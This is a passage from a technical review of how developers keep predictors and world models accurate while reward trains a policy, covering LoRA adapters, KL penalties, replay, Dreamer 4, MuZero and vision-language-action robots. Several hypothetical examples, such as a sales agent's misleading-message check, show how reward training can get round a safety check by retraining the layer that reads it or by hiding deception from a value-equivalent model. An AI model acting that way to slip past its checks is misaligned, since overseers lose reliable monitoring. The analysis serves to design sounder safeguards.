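An adapter inside the predictor is the easiest of these to misread, because training on reward can change the predictor's forecast for the same input even though LoRA leaves the base model frozen. *Macaron-V1* (2026) describes an agent system with four adapters, for chat, agent tasks, coding and user interfaces, on one frozen base of 744 billion parameters. Each adapter has about 7.7 billion parameters, roughly 1% of the base. The report states that the base weights cannot drift, but that this "does not guarantee retained system behavior" when the adapters, the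 routing or the surrounding software change.

In that system, the chat adapter decides which adapter answers each request, so changing it could alter the answer to a coding question even if the base model and the coding adapter stayed the same. In a test on 6,448 examples drawn from the training data, the chat adapter chose a different adapter from the labelled one 57 times.

A fully frozen predictor gives the same output for the same input, but later layers can learn to use that output differently. The sales agent described earlier has a safety check that blocks any message with more than a 10% chance of misleading the buyer. Suppose the predictor is frozen, but a trainable layer uses its forecast to determine whether the message is sent. The predictor can still output 40% for a misleading message while reward trains the later layer to accept 40%. To keep the rule, the developer has to freeze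 the 10% limit as well as the predictor.

### Penalties and replay

A KL penalty and replay (another name for rehearsal) restrain what the model does instead of which weights may change.

OpenAI used both in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which trained its InstructGPT models by reinforcement learning. The objective to maximize has this form:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D_{\mathrm{pretrain}}}\big[\log\pi(z)\big]$$

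The first part is the reward for answer y to prompt x, minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model (the model before reinforcement learning). The second part, replay, rewards the model for continuing to predict text z from the pretraining data. *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains that the replay term was meant to repair drops in performance on public language tests.

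If the training prompts all concern bug fixes, the KL penalty never measures how the model translates Portuguese. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, show what a guarantee about old tasks would require. Let D be the average KL divergence per token between the old and new models, measured on the old task's prompts and the old model's answers. If answers have at most H tokens and rewards span a range of B, the expected reward on the old task changes by at most

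$$B\sqrt{\frac{H}{2}\,D}$$

For answers of 1,000 tokens and rewards between 0 and 1, D must be below 0.00002 to guarantee a change of no more than 10 percentage points. The real loss may be much smaller than the bound, but a developer who measures KL divergence only on new prompts doesn't know D.

Luo and colleagues also tested GRPO's ordinary KL penalty, using reinforcement learning to train vision-language models on a sequence of tasks that included medical questions, navigation and financial charts. The models forgot earlier tasks, and the penalty did not reduce the forgetting but made new tasks harder to learn. This seems to conflict with Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that KL divergence on the new task predicts forgetting. Luo and colleagues argue that it can predict forgetting only when the old and new tasks are similar enough. That would reconcile the results, but it would also mean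 that the penalty is least dependable when the new task is most different from the earlier ones.

A penalty can also preserve behavior that the developer wants to change. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that if the reference model makes mistakes, a penalty on the full distribution of answers limits the accuracy of even the best possible policy. Under Korbak's formula, if the reference model is right 60% of the time, a correct answer earns 1 and β = 1, the best policy is right only 80% of the time. The paper proposes applying the penalty only to the distribution of correct answers.

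*GLM-5* removes the penalty entirely from reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks to speed up improvement. Later training stages can erode earlier skills, so a final stage uses a form of replay, training the model to match its own earlier checkpoints on prompts from those checkpoints' training data.

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026) report in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* that replay has different effects in supervised and reinforcement learning. They analyse a simplified model that divides its probability between an old behaviour and a new one. With supervised training on new data alone, the loss is smallest when the old behaviour has zero probability, even if the model already performs it perfectly. If a fraction of the training data is old, the loss is smallest when the old behaviour has the same fraction of the probability.

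For reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, they find that replay doesn't change the best model. It only ensures that each batch contains some old examples, so that no batch consists only of new data by chance. But this result assumes that the reward and the reference model define a target that already includes the old behaviour in the right proportion. Otherwise, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the model keeps that behaviour.

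Some methods penalize changes to weights without forbidding them. After each task, Luo and colleagues mark the weights that moved most, on the theory that the old behaviour is most sensitive to them. During later tasks, they add a penalty proportional to how far the marked weights move. In their experiments, this reduced forgetting without stored data from old tasks. Unlike a frozen weight, a marked weight will still move if the reward for moving it is large enough.

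## Agents with a separate world model

A predictor is easiest to protect when it is a world model with its own training objective. The policy can then train on the world model's predictions, which researchers call imagination training, and reward needs to update only the policy. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) presents Dreamer 4, an agent that learned to play Minecraft this way. It learned from 2,541 hours of recorded human play and did not interact with the real game until testing.

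### Dreamer 4, phase by phase

Training starts with a tokenizer with 400 million parameters, which learns from video alone to compress each frame into a small set of numbers. The developers then freeze the tokenizer and train a transformer (the type of network behind modern language models) with 1.6 billion parameters to predict each frame's numbers from the earlier frames and the player's mouse and keyboard actions. This phase involves no reward.

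In the second phase, the same transformer learns to act. Hafner and colleagues add inputs called agent tokens, which specify the current task, such as mining iron ore. Small networks called heads take the transformer's output at these tokens and predict the human player's next actions and the rewards in the recording. This supervised training also updates the transformer's weights. Hafner and colleagues keep training on the video-prediction loss to preserve the transformer's existing abilities, much as replay does in a language model.

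Reward is only a label for the transformer to predict in this phase, so overestimating it can't lower the loss. But the choice of clips could still make the predictions too optimistic. Half of the training clips are an ordinary sample, and the other half all show a player completing one of the tasks. Suppose players who break a certain kind of block find iron behind it 10% of the time. In the mixed data, they would find it 55% of the time. Hafner and colleagues apply the video loss only to the ordinary half to avoid these "optimistic generations".

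Reinforcement learning begins in the third phase. Starting from a recorded scene, the transformer generates what happens next while the policy head chooses actions. The reward head scores the imagined events, and a new value head learns to estimate the total future reward from each state. Training updates only the policy and value heads. The policy head minimizes

$$\frac{1-\alpha}{|D^-|}\sum_{D^-}\ln\pi(a\mid s)-\frac{\alpha}{|D^+|}\sum_{D^+}\ln\pi(a\mid s)+\frac{\beta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{prior}}\big)$$

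where D⁺ holds the imagined steps that turned out at least as well as the value head expected, D⁻ holds the rest, and N is the total number of steps. The first two terms make actions in D⁻ less likely and actions in D⁺ more likely, with equal weight on the two sets (α = 0.5). The last term, with β = 0.3, keeps the policy close to π_prior, a frozen copy of the policy that learned from human play.

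The transformer is therefore fully protected only in the third phase. In the second, training for action changes the network that makes the predictions, and the video loss keeps those predictions from degrading.

Freezing the transformer seems to have reduced performance only slightly. Hafner and colleagues note that training all of it in the third phase gives small additional benefits and takes more computing power. It also requires continuing to train on the losses for video, rewards and the policy prior, or the transformer would get worse at those tasks. In Driess and colleagues' robot, by contrast, freezing the backbone reduced performance to 0%. The second phase probably explains much of the difference, because Dreamer 4's transformer had already learned features that help in choosing actions before the developers froze it, whereas the robot's backbone had not.

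### A mask that hides the task

Tokens in a transformer exchange information through attention, and a mask can prevent some tokens from attending to others. In Dreamer 4, agent tokens can attend to all other tokens, but no other token can attend to them. The predicted video therefore can't depend directly on the task. Hafner and colleagues call this crucial for avoiding "causal confusion", because the task should affect the future only through the agent's actions.

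Without the mask, a task label could reveal upcoming events, since the labels come from events in the recordings. The transformer might learn to predict a diamond behind the next block whenever the task was to find one. Setting that task would then be enough to make diamonds appear in imagined rollouts, so training in them would do little to teach the policy to search.

The mask keeps information about the task out of the predictions, but it doesn't protect the weights that produce the video tokens. The agent tokens read the video tokens, so gradients from the action loss can still flow back and train those weights. A stop-gradient at the same place would block those gradients, but it wouldn't hide the task from the predictions.

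Actions may also carry misleading information. Dreamer 4's transformer has a context of 9.6 seconds. If a recorded player saw a diamond half a minute before digging straight towards it, the context includes the digging but not the sighting. The transformer could learn that such digging turns up diamonds, and then predict them for a policy that digs the same way without any information about where they are.

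### Results in Minecraft

Hafner and colleagues tested each agent in 1,000 hour-long games, starting with no items in a random world. A fixed list of subtasks guided the agent towards a diamond. The table gives the percentage of games in which each agent obtained an item. "Copying" means supervised training to reproduce recorded human actions.

| Agent | Stone pickaxe | Iron ingot | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
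|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying, from scratch | 53.8 | 4.3 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Copying, from Gemma 3 | 76.7 | 22.5 | 11.2 | 0.0 |
| Dreamer 4 before reinforcement learning | 89.4 | 27.8 | 16.9 | 0.0 |
| Dreamer 4 after reinforcement learning | 90.1 | 39.5 | 29.0 | 0.7 |

Hafner and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3, a pretrained vision-language model, to play Minecraft. Starting from Gemma 3 raised the success rate for the iron pickaxe from 0.6% to 11.2%, and starting from Dreamer 4's own world model raised it to 16.9%. The world model therefore learned a lot that was useful for playing the game by learning to predict its video.

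Reinforcement learning then raised the rate from 16.9% to 29.0% with the transformer frozen. In the games where it succeeded, the policy also reached the iron pickaxe faster, in 13.3 minutes on average instead of 17.0. The diamond result is much weaker evidence because 0.7% is only seven games.

These results show that a policy can improve substantially using a frozen predictor. The paper doesn't compare the predictions of frozen and unfrozen transformers after reinforcement learning, so it doesn't establish how much accuracy freezing preserved.

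A developer needs an accurate world model before freezing it. Hafner and colleagues measured how far generated videos were from real ones using the Fréchet Video Distance, where lower is better. Their basic design scored 306 and the final one 57. One change, measuring the loss on the predicted frames instead of on the direction from noise to frame, cut the score from 326 to 151. A person playing inside the world model completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with 5 in the best earlier Minecraft model they tested. But items in the player's inventory sometimes changed for no reason.

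### World models that keep learning

The earlier Dreamer agents started without pretrained knowledge, and their world models kept learning throughout training. *Dream to Control* (2019) introduced the original Dreamer, in which the gradient of the imagined reward passes back through the world model's predictions to the policy. This gradient shifts the policy toward actions with better predicted outcomes.

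*Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020) states the separation explicitly for DreamerV2. The world model stays fixed while the policy learns, so gradients from the policy and value networks don't affect it. Between those updates, it learns from the agent's growing record of real experience. The repair firm's agent with a stop-gradient and a second loss works the same way, with the forecast trained on actual outcomes and the policy adapting to the forecast. Mete and colleagues' optimistic version of DreamerV3 deliberately broke this separation.

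Reward still has some influence on DreamerV2's world model, which learns to predict rewards as well as images. Hafner and colleagues trained two other versions of the agent, each with one of these signals blocked from shaping the model's internal states. On 55 Atari games, with scores capped at 1, the human world record, the full agent averaged 0.25. The average was 0.24 with the reward signal blocked and 0.01 with the image signal blocked.

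The result for reward is less clear on other measures. Removing the reward signal improved scores on 15 games, worsened them on 22 and left 18 about the same. It also nearly halved the uncapped average score relative to a human player, from 11.33 to 6.18, although a few games with enormous scores dominate that average. The image signal clearly matters on every measure. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) found that DreamerV3 also depends on reconstructing its inputs, across 14 tasks.

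An objective unrelated to reward can miss details that matter for the task, though. DreamerV2 did badly at Video Pinball, which its developers suspect was because the ball is a single pixel. Getting that pixel wrong barely changes the image loss, but the agent needs to know where the ball is to play well.

### MuZero and value equivalence

MuZero takes the opposite approach and trains its world model to predict only what planning needs. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, describe a network that converts what the agent observes into a hidden state, and then updates that state for each move the agent considers. At each step it predicts the immediate reward r, the value v (the expected future reward) and the policy p. A search through possible sequences of moves uses these predictions to choose one. The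 training loss is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{K}\Big[\ell^{r}(u_{t+k},r_t^k)+\ell^{v}(z_{t+k},v_t^k)+\ell^{p}(\pi_{t+k},p_t^k)\Big]+c\,\|\theta\|^2$$

where u is the observed reward, z is the return and π is the set of move probabilities that the search recommended. The last term keeps the weights small. The network looks K = 5 moves ahead during training. Nothing in the loss compares the hidden state with the real state of the game, and all the weights learn together.

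Unlike in Levine's example, predicting too much reward increases MuZero's loss, because the targets are observed rewards and results, supplemented in Atari by the search's own estimates. But the loss doesn't directly train the model to be accurate about anything that doesn't affect its predictions of reward, value and policy.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the theory behind this. For a policy π and a function v that assigns a value to each state, a model makes the one-step estimate

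$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s)=\mathbb{E}\big[r(s,a)+\gamma\,v(s')\big]$$

where the policy supplies the action a, the model supplies the next state s′, and γ discounts later rewards. Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and value functions, if they give the same estimate for every pair.

Such a model can leave out whether the sales agent misleads buyers. Suppose a message always leads to a sale worth 1, but 40% of buyers are misled. A model that predicts no buyer is misled still gives the correct value, 1, and is value equivalent to the true model. If the developer adds a rule that makes a sale to a misled buyer worth −1, the true value falls to 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, but the model still gives 1. A safety check that uses the model to predict whether a buyer will be misled would miss the 40% who are.

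Adding policies and value functions narrows the set of possible models, and Grimm and colleagues prove that with enough of them, only the true model remains. For example, an environment with 10 states, 4 actions and known rewards has 360 free numbers in its transition probabilities. With 4 policies and 5 value functions, all suitably independent, their bound still allows up to 200 of those numbers to vary. The bound reaches zero only at 10 value functions, one for each state. A model used for many different goals must therefore match the true environment much more closely than one used for a single reward.

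The argument for value equivalence rests on networks' limited capacity. Grimm and colleagues prove that when no model in a class can represent the environment exactly, the one that best fits the observed transitions may give wrong values even if another model in the class gives the right ones. In Video Pinball, a network can reproduce nearly the whole screen but leave out the ball, which suggests how this can happen in practice.

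MuZero's results also support the approach. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go, although AlphaZero, an earlier program, had the rules built in. On 57 Atari games, MuZero's median score was about 20 times a human player's. DreamerV3 later outperformed MuZero on Atari with a fraction of the computing power, but the two agents also differ in how they plan and learn, so this result doesn't show which objective is better.

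Value equivalence lets a world model ignore details that don't affect expected reward, which is sensible for a fixed game with a reliable score. It works poorly for safety checks, because rules such as "do not deceive" often distinguish between outcomes that receive the same reward. MuZero also has no separate predictor that a developer could protect while training the rest of the agent, because its value and policy losses train the world model itself.

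### When a frozen model goes stale

Freezing a world model can also cause problems, because a better policy may reach places the model never learned about. Suppose a mining agent has a frozen world model trained on recordings of players who lacked the tools to enter deep caves. The model predicts the same 2% chance of falling into lava on each trip for deep caves as for shallow ones, but the true chance in deep caves is 30%. A successful deep trip gives a reward of 10, a fall gives −20, and a shallow trip always gives 3.

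At first the policy can't reach the deep caves either, so the error does no harm. Then reinforcement learning teaches it to make the tools. According to the model, a deep trip is worth 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 20 = 9.4, but it is really worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1, which is less than the shallow trip. Further practice inside the model can't reveal the mistake, because the model also determines how often the policy falls during that practice. Reward has taught the policy to go where the prediction was already wrong, though it hasn't distorted the prediction itself, and policies can learn to exploit such errors.

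He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) measured this effect in *What model does MuZero learn?*. They trained MuZero agents with no weights frozen, saved them at many points in training, and used the model from one point to evaluate the policy from another. Evaluating a later policy with an early model is equivalent to using a frozen model. Models were most accurate when evaluating the policy saved at the same point. In two simple control tasks, Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors about later policies. The effect was weaker in the Atari game Breakout, perhaps because that test looked only 5 steps ahead instead of 10.

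MuZero partly avoids the problem by favouring familiar actions in its search. When He et al. removed this preference and let the search rely on the learned model alone, the search failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. Dreamer 4's KL penalty probably helps in a similar way, by keeping the policy close to the human play that the transformer learned from. The penalty may also stop the policy from finding strategies that differ greatly from human ones.

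He and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that models trained to reconstruct observations may cope better with unfamiliar policies because they learn from a richer signal. Such models still need relevant data. When Hafner and colleagues trained Dreamer 4 only on Minecraft's ordinary world, it generated poor video of the Nether, a lava-filled underworld. They then trained a version on video from the whole game, but included the players' actions only for the ordinary world. In the Nether and the End, another separate region, this version achieved 76% to 80% of the accuracy gain from training with all the actions. Training on varied video before freezing the world model may therefore prevent some errors, even if some of it lacks recorded actions.

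The mix of behaviour in the data also matters. In *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models*, Kim (2026) trained world models on fixed recordings of 26 Atari games, then used reinforcement learning to train policies entirely inside those models. Kim explains that random play never reaches the later stages of some games, while a model trained only on expert play typically collapses when the policy departs from the expert's path. The recordings therefore began with random actions and gradually shifted to expert play, with about 9% of actions random overall.

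On a scale where random play scores 0 and the expert scores 1, the policies reached a median of 0.77, and they beat the expert in Amidar, Gopher and Seaquest. So a policy can outperform the one that supplied the data even if the world model is never updated. But Kim's recordings came from a skilled player. The mining agent's problem is harder because its recordings stop before the dangerous part of the game.

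A more direct remedy is to keep training the world model on real outcomes, but still not train it to maximize reward, as earlier versions of Dreamer do. After enough real deep trips, the mining agent's model would learn that about 30% end in lava. This requires letting a partly trained policy act in the real world, which Dreamer 4 avoids because it can be unsafe for robots. Hafner and colleagues call small amounts of corrective real experience a promising next step.

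Fresh experience doesn't correct every error. If the model put the chance of lava at 50% when it was really 5%, the agent would stay in the shallow caves and never discover the error. The optimism in Mete and colleagues' method is meant to counter this problem.

Language agents can keep their predictions current too, but usually without a separate world model. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* trains prediction on the current policy's runs, so the training data include the new situations the policy reaches. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) first rewards a language model for predicting a next state close in meaning to the real one, then for completing tasks. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, this raised the success rate from 81.0% with task reward alone to 87.9%.

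That first stage rewards accurate predictions, so it doesn't create the wishful thinking that Byrnes described. But each prediction gets a reward of 1 if it is close enough to what happened and 0 otherwise. The model therefore gets the most reward by always predicting the most likely outcome, and, as with the 1 − p loss described earlier, the reward doesn't encourage it to express uncertainty. The second stage then trains the same model for task success, so there is no separate predictor that the developer could freeze.

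## Control policies built on a pretrained backbone

Dreamer 4's developers froze its transformer after it had learned to play Minecraft. Most robot developers instead start with a backbone that has never controlled anything, a vision-language model trained on images and text from the web. They fine-tune it on recordings of people operating robots to make a vision-language-action model.

Developers hope that knowledge from the web will carry over to the robot. Pretrained weights can help with control even when the task has nothing to do with language. Reid, Yamada and Gu (2022), in *Can Wikipedia Help Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, fine-tuned small language models on recorded runs of simulated walking and hopping robots. They treated offline reinforcement learning as supervised learning and did not freeze the pretrained weights. A model pretrained on Wikipedia averaged 78.3 on a scale where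 an expert scores 100, compared with 74.7 for a model of the same size without pretraining. But a model pretrained on images averaged only 3.7, so pretrained weights can also be a bad starting point.

A robot needs joint angles or hand positions many times a second, but a vision-language model outputs words. Some developers have the model write movements as tokens, which requires no new parts but is slow. π0-FAST, which works this way, takes about 0.75 seconds to produce one second of movement. Others attach an action expert, a added module that produces the movements. π0, a related model with an action expert, can update its commands 10 times a second, compared with 1.3 for π0-FAST.

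The expert starts with random weights, so its gradients can harm the backbone. Suppose one backbone activation, h = 1, indicates that a spoon is in view. The expert multiplies h by a weight w to get a movement, and the recorded movement is 1, so the loss is ½(wh − 1)² and its gradient with respect to h is w(wh − 1). If w starts at 0.5, the gradient is −0.25 and training increases h, but if w starts at −0.5, the gradient is 0.75 and training decreases h. The direction of the change depends on w's random starting value, and the backbone's spoon signal may already be worse by the time the expert has learned sensible weights.

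### Knowledge insulation

Driess and colleagues' remedy, knowledge insulation, blocks the expert's gradients from reaching the backbone and gives the backbone another way to learn about actions. They attached a 300-million-parameter expert to PaliGemma, a vision-language model whose language part has 2 billion parameters. All the training was imitation learning (copying recorded movements, without reward), and the backbone remained trainable.

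The backbone learns to write each recorded movement as tokens. A compression method called FAST describes the movement as a sum of waves, rounds the size of each wave, and packs the results into a short sequence. The expert learns the same movement as continuous numbers. Training mixes the recorded actions a with random noise ω, and the expert f learns to predict the difference between the noise and the actions. On a working robot, the expert starts from pure noise and removes it in a few steps. The combined loss is

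$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_j \log p(\ell_{j+1}\mid x_{1:j})+\alpha\,\big\|\omega-a-f(\tilde a)\big\|^2$$

where ℓ stands for the text and action tokens, x for the tokens so far, and ã for the noisy actions. The robot never uses the action tokens. Their only purpose is to give the backbone activations that are useful for movement.

The expert reads the backbone only through attention. In an attention layer, each token produces a query, a key and a value. The match between one token's query and another's key determines how much weight the second token gets, and the layer's output is a weighted average of the values. Using b for the backbone and a for the expert, and leaving out the mask, Driess and colleagues compute the expert's output as

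$$\big(P_{ab}\;\;P_{aa}\big)=\mathrm{softmax}\big(Q_a\,\mathrm{sg}(K_b)^{\top}\;\;\;Q_aK_a^{\top}\big),\qquad E_a=P_{ab}\,\mathrm{sg}(V_b)+P_{aa}V_a$$

The stop-gradient, sg, has to cover both the keys and the values, because the backbone's weights produce both. If it covered only the values, the expert's loss could still train the backbone, through the keys, to shift the expert's attention to different parts of the image. No backbone token attends to the expert, so blocking both keeps all of the expert's gradients out of the backbone. The two losses then train separate sets of weights, so α no longer has to balance them and can be 1.

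A mask also stops the expert and the action tokens from attending to each other. Otherwise, the expert could learn to copy the movement from the tokens, which won't be there when the robot runs.

Driess and colleagues say that blocking the gradient is sensible "if and only if" the backbone also learns to predict actions directly. Without another loss, blocking the gradient would freeze the backbone, and their frozen backbone scored 0%. They explain that ordinary vision-language models have never been trained on robot data, so their activations lack the information needed for control.

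That condition seems right for fast, precise movement, but it doesn't hold for every task. Szot and colleagues' household robot did fairly well using a frozen language model that had never been trained to act, probably because choosing among ready-made skills is close to what a language model already represents.

### What the block achieved

Driess and colleagues tested robots on household tasks, giving each model 10 attempts per task. In one task, the robot had to open a drawer in an unfamiliar kitchen, put three objects inside and close it. Their method did much better than every alternative they tried. Without the stop-gradient, the robot had trouble following the instruction. With a frozen backbone, it scored 0% on this task and on folding shirts.

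The older π0 recipe, which trains the backbone only through the expert, needed 7.5 times as many steps as the new method to reach similar performance at clearing a table. The new method's speed probably comes from teaching the backbone to predict action tokens, not from the stop-gradient, because π0-FAST, which has no expert, trained just as quickly.

On DROID, a set of tabletop tasks for a real robot arm, the new method scored 0.55, π0 scored 0.49 and π0-FAST scored 0.45, each ±0.09. These ranges overlap, so the scores are weak evidence that the new method is better.

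Co-training on ordinary vision-language data, such as captions and questions about images, sometimes worked as well as the stop-gradient. When Driess and colleagues included such data, models without the stop-gradient also followed instructions well, both in clearing the table and in handling unfamiliar objects. The extra data were particularly important for unfamiliar objects. When one model learned from many kinds of robot, however, removing the stop-gradient still reduced how much of the table the robot cleared.

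Another comparison supports the idea that new random weights cause the damage. A model that reused the backbone's own weights to produce continuous actions, and added only small new layers, followed language instructions better than π0. Even with insulation, robots sometimes failed to follow instructions. Driess and colleagues suspect that the recordings are part of the cause, because a model can often predict the task from the scene alone.

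### Freezing part of the backbone

A developer can freeze only the parts of the backbone most worth preserving and train the rest. *MAPS* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests this on models with two vision encoders. DINOv2 is good at shape and depth, and SigLIP matches images to text. All the training was supervised, on recorded robot behaviour. The table gives success rates in percent on two simulated benchmarks, SimplerEnv and LIBERO-90. "Changed" tasks have unfamiliar objects or surroundings.

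| Frozen parts | SimplerEnv, familiar | SimplerEnv, changed | LIBERO-90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.5 | 8.9 | 83 |
| Both vision encoders | 20.0 | 15.0 | 92 |
| DINOv2 only | 30.5 | 33.6 | 89 |
| SigLIP only | 31.0 | 29.7 | 73 |
| Early language layers | 0.0 | 2.2 | 91 |
| All language layers | 0.0 | 1.2 | 29 |
| Everything | 0.0 | 0.0 | 19 |

Freezing everything failed here too, although not completely on LIBERO-90. Freezing only the vision encoders helped on both benchmarks, which suggests that training them on recorded robot behaviour had been making them worse. The language layers had to stay trainable, perhaps because they turn visual input into movement.

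Freezing the early language layers raised success on LIBERO-90 from 83% to 91% but reduced it to zero on SimplerEnv, so the results don't support a simple rule. The two benchmarks used different models as well as different tasks, so the table can't show why the results differed. Huang and colleagues conclude that freezing is too rigid. Their method instead pulls weights back towards their pretrained values, with a pull that is strong in the early vision layers and weakens towards the later language layers. They report improvements of up to 30%.

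### Following instructions and answering questions

A robot model that follows instructions may have lost most of its backbone's abilities. In *Bring Back Language to Actions*, Aissi, Sigaud and colleagues (2026) tested PaliGemma and two robot models built from it on a standard set of questions about photographs. PaliGemma scored 53.8, π0-FAST 9.9 and π0.5 8.2. Both robot models had supervised training with an unfrozen backbone. π0.5 had also trained on vision-language data, and Driess and colleagues describe their method as an extension of the π0.5 recipe.

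π0.5 still showed some knowledge in its captions, producing relevant fragments such as "Kitchen pan", but it no longer combined them into a description. A low score on questions can therefore reflect a damaged ability to answer as well as missing knowledge.

OpenVLA, another robot model, gives a clearer example. Its developers fine-tuned a vision-language model called Prismatic on a large collection of robot recordings. *Actions as Language* (Hancock, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that OpenVLA scored zero on 10 of 12 vision-language benchmarks. Some of these are multiple-choice tests, on which guessing would score well above zero. OpenVLA had probably stopped giving usable answers, so the zeros don't show how much it still knew.

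Hancock and colleagues thought the action format was part of the problem. OpenVLA represents movements with tokens that its language model almost never uses, so training has to make very unlikely outputs likely. Their own model, VLM2VLA, describes movements in ordinary language, such as "move forward by 4.2 centimeters". Before any robot training, the base model already assigned much higher probability to such text than to the rare tokens. Smaller changes to the model should therefore be enough, and a low-rank adapter can make them while the base weights stay frozen.

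VLM2VLA builds on the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, using supervised training on a set of robot recordings that Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, relabeled in words. It first names the next subtask, then describes the rough direction of movement, and finally writes the distances. A separate Gemini model checks the result and determines whether to repeat the subtask or go on to the next one.

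VLM2VLA kept more than 85% of Gemma's performance on the question-answering benchmarks. Its score for reading text in images fell only from 68.9 to 64.9, and its score on charts improved. To test whether the wording of the actions was responsible, Hancock and colleagues trained a second adapter on the same data but replaced the digits in the movements with rare tokens. The second adapter did about as well on most of the questions, so training an adapter seems to have preserved the knowledge, whatever the format of the actions.

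Describing actions in ordinary words helped the robot use its pretrained knowledge. In one test, it had to pick up the object above a picture of Ash Ketchum, a cartoon character who did not appear in the robot data. VLM2VLA succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 30% for the version that used rare tokens. Both could still answer questions about images, but the rare-token version was worse at using what it had learned to choose actions. A developer who wants a robot to act on its pretrained knowledge therefore needs to do more than preserve it.

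OpenVLA had a different base model and different training data, so the contrast with it is less informative than it looks. A fairer test would also fully fine-tune Gemma on the relabelled recordings. VLM2VLA is also slow, taking a median of 6.1 seconds for each round of action generation. It can move the robot's hand but not rotate it. On simple tasks like those in the training data, OpenVLA still did best.

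Aissi and colleagues instead tried to repair robot models after training. They subtracted PaliGemma's weights from the robot model's weights and split the difference in each layer into separate directions. They then learned how much of each direction to keep by training on both descriptions and actions while keeping both original models frozen. This raised π0.5's score on questions about photographs from 8.2 to 48.7. Success rates on three sets of robot tasks went from 88% to about 89%, from 90% to about 88%, and from 96% to about 93%.

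Simple averaging did not work; an equal mix of PaliGemma and π0-FAST scored 21.7 on the questions and 0% on every set of robot tasks. The successful merge shows that one set of weights can support both abilities, which means much of the knowledge loss in ordinary robot training is avoidable. It doesn't show that π0.5 had retained that knowledge, since the method put much of PaliGemma back.

### Reward training with the backbone frozen

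Knowledge insulation relies on recordings of the actions the backbone should predict, which may not exist in reinforcement learning. *Improving Vision-Language-Action Model with Online Reinforcement Learning* (Guo, Zhang et al., 2025) addresses this with iRe-VLA, a method that lets the robot discover successful actions and then uses them as training data.

They began with BLIP-2, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, and added a small action head. Training goes through these stages:

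1. The model learns from expert recordings by supervised training.
2. The robot tries a new task and receives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Reinforcement learning updates only the action head and a critic, which estimates future reward. The backbone is frozen.
3. The backbone and the action head learn together, by supervised training, from the expert recordings and the robot's own successful attempts.

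The second and third stages then repeat for each new task. Guo and colleagues say that the third stage trains the whole model, but they train the backbone through a LoRA adapter, so the backbone's original weights stay frozen in every stage. The stages differ in whether the adapter is trained.

The iRe-VLA paper compares its method with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method that limits the size of each update. In the PPO runs, reward also trained the backbone, and the model was trained on expert recordings after each task. On five new tasks in Metaworld, a simulated benchmark, the supervised model succeeded 41% of the time on average, PPO 35% and iRe-VLA 89%. On the 25 original tasks, PPO reduced success from 83% to 69%, while iRe-VLA kept it at 83%. On 10 tasks that neither method had trained on, PPO reduced success from 51% to 39%, while iRe-VLA raised it to 80%.

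Guo and colleagues think noisy reward gradients damaged the pretrained representations, much as the random expert did in Driess and colleagues' robot. The results fit that explanation, but PPO also failed to learn most of the new tasks. Unstable training could explain both the damage and the failure to learn, and a more stable algorithm might have trained the backbone without this damage.

A version that kept the backbone's adapter fixed in both the second and third stages did worse than the full iRe-VLA method. The paper suggests that the action head is too small to learn everything by itself, and that the robot's own experience improves the backbone's activations for new tasks. This version did not fail the way Driess and colleagues' frozen backbone did, probably because iRe-VLA's backbone had already adapted to robot data in the first stage.

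Freezing also reduced the compute needed for training. On a real robot, Guo and colleagues ran the frozen backbone only once per image and stored the result. One consumer graphics card could then handle the reward stage, which took about an hour for each new task. Success at picking up eggplants and carrots rose from 35% to 80%.

No reward gradient reaches the backbone's adapter in iRe-VLA, but reward still affects the adapter by determining which data it trains on. If the robot sometimes grabs a carrot by the leaves, and this works one time in five, only the successful attempts enter the dataset. The third stage then trains the adapter to copy them as if the grasp were reliable. Guo and colleagues measured success rates, which would reveal a habit that often fails, but they didn't test what the backbone could still describe or predict.

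### Reward training through an adapter

A developer can also use reward to train an adapter throughout the backbone. Poyarkov, Staroverov and Panov (2026) did this with OpenVLA in *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning*, freezing the base weights and training a LoRA adapter with PPO. They started with a model that had already learned from a small set of demonstrations of the task, and asked whether more demonstrations could speed up reward training.

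The researchers first trained a separate adapter to copy 2,000 demonstrations. In their best method, a KL penalty kept the reward-trained model close to this copying model. The penalty stayed constant for 100,000 steps, then faded to zero over the next 200,000. In another method, the reward-trained adapter learned to copy the demonstrations directly, on the same schedule. The table gives success rates in percent. "Changed" scenes differ from the training scenes in appearance, instructions or the movements required.

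| How the adapter learned | Steps with reward | Familiar scenes | Changed scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying only | 0 | 82 | 62 |
| PPO | 1 million | 75 | 64 |
| PPO | 2 million | 92 | 77 |
| PPO, starting from the copying adapter | 1 million | 87 | 69 |
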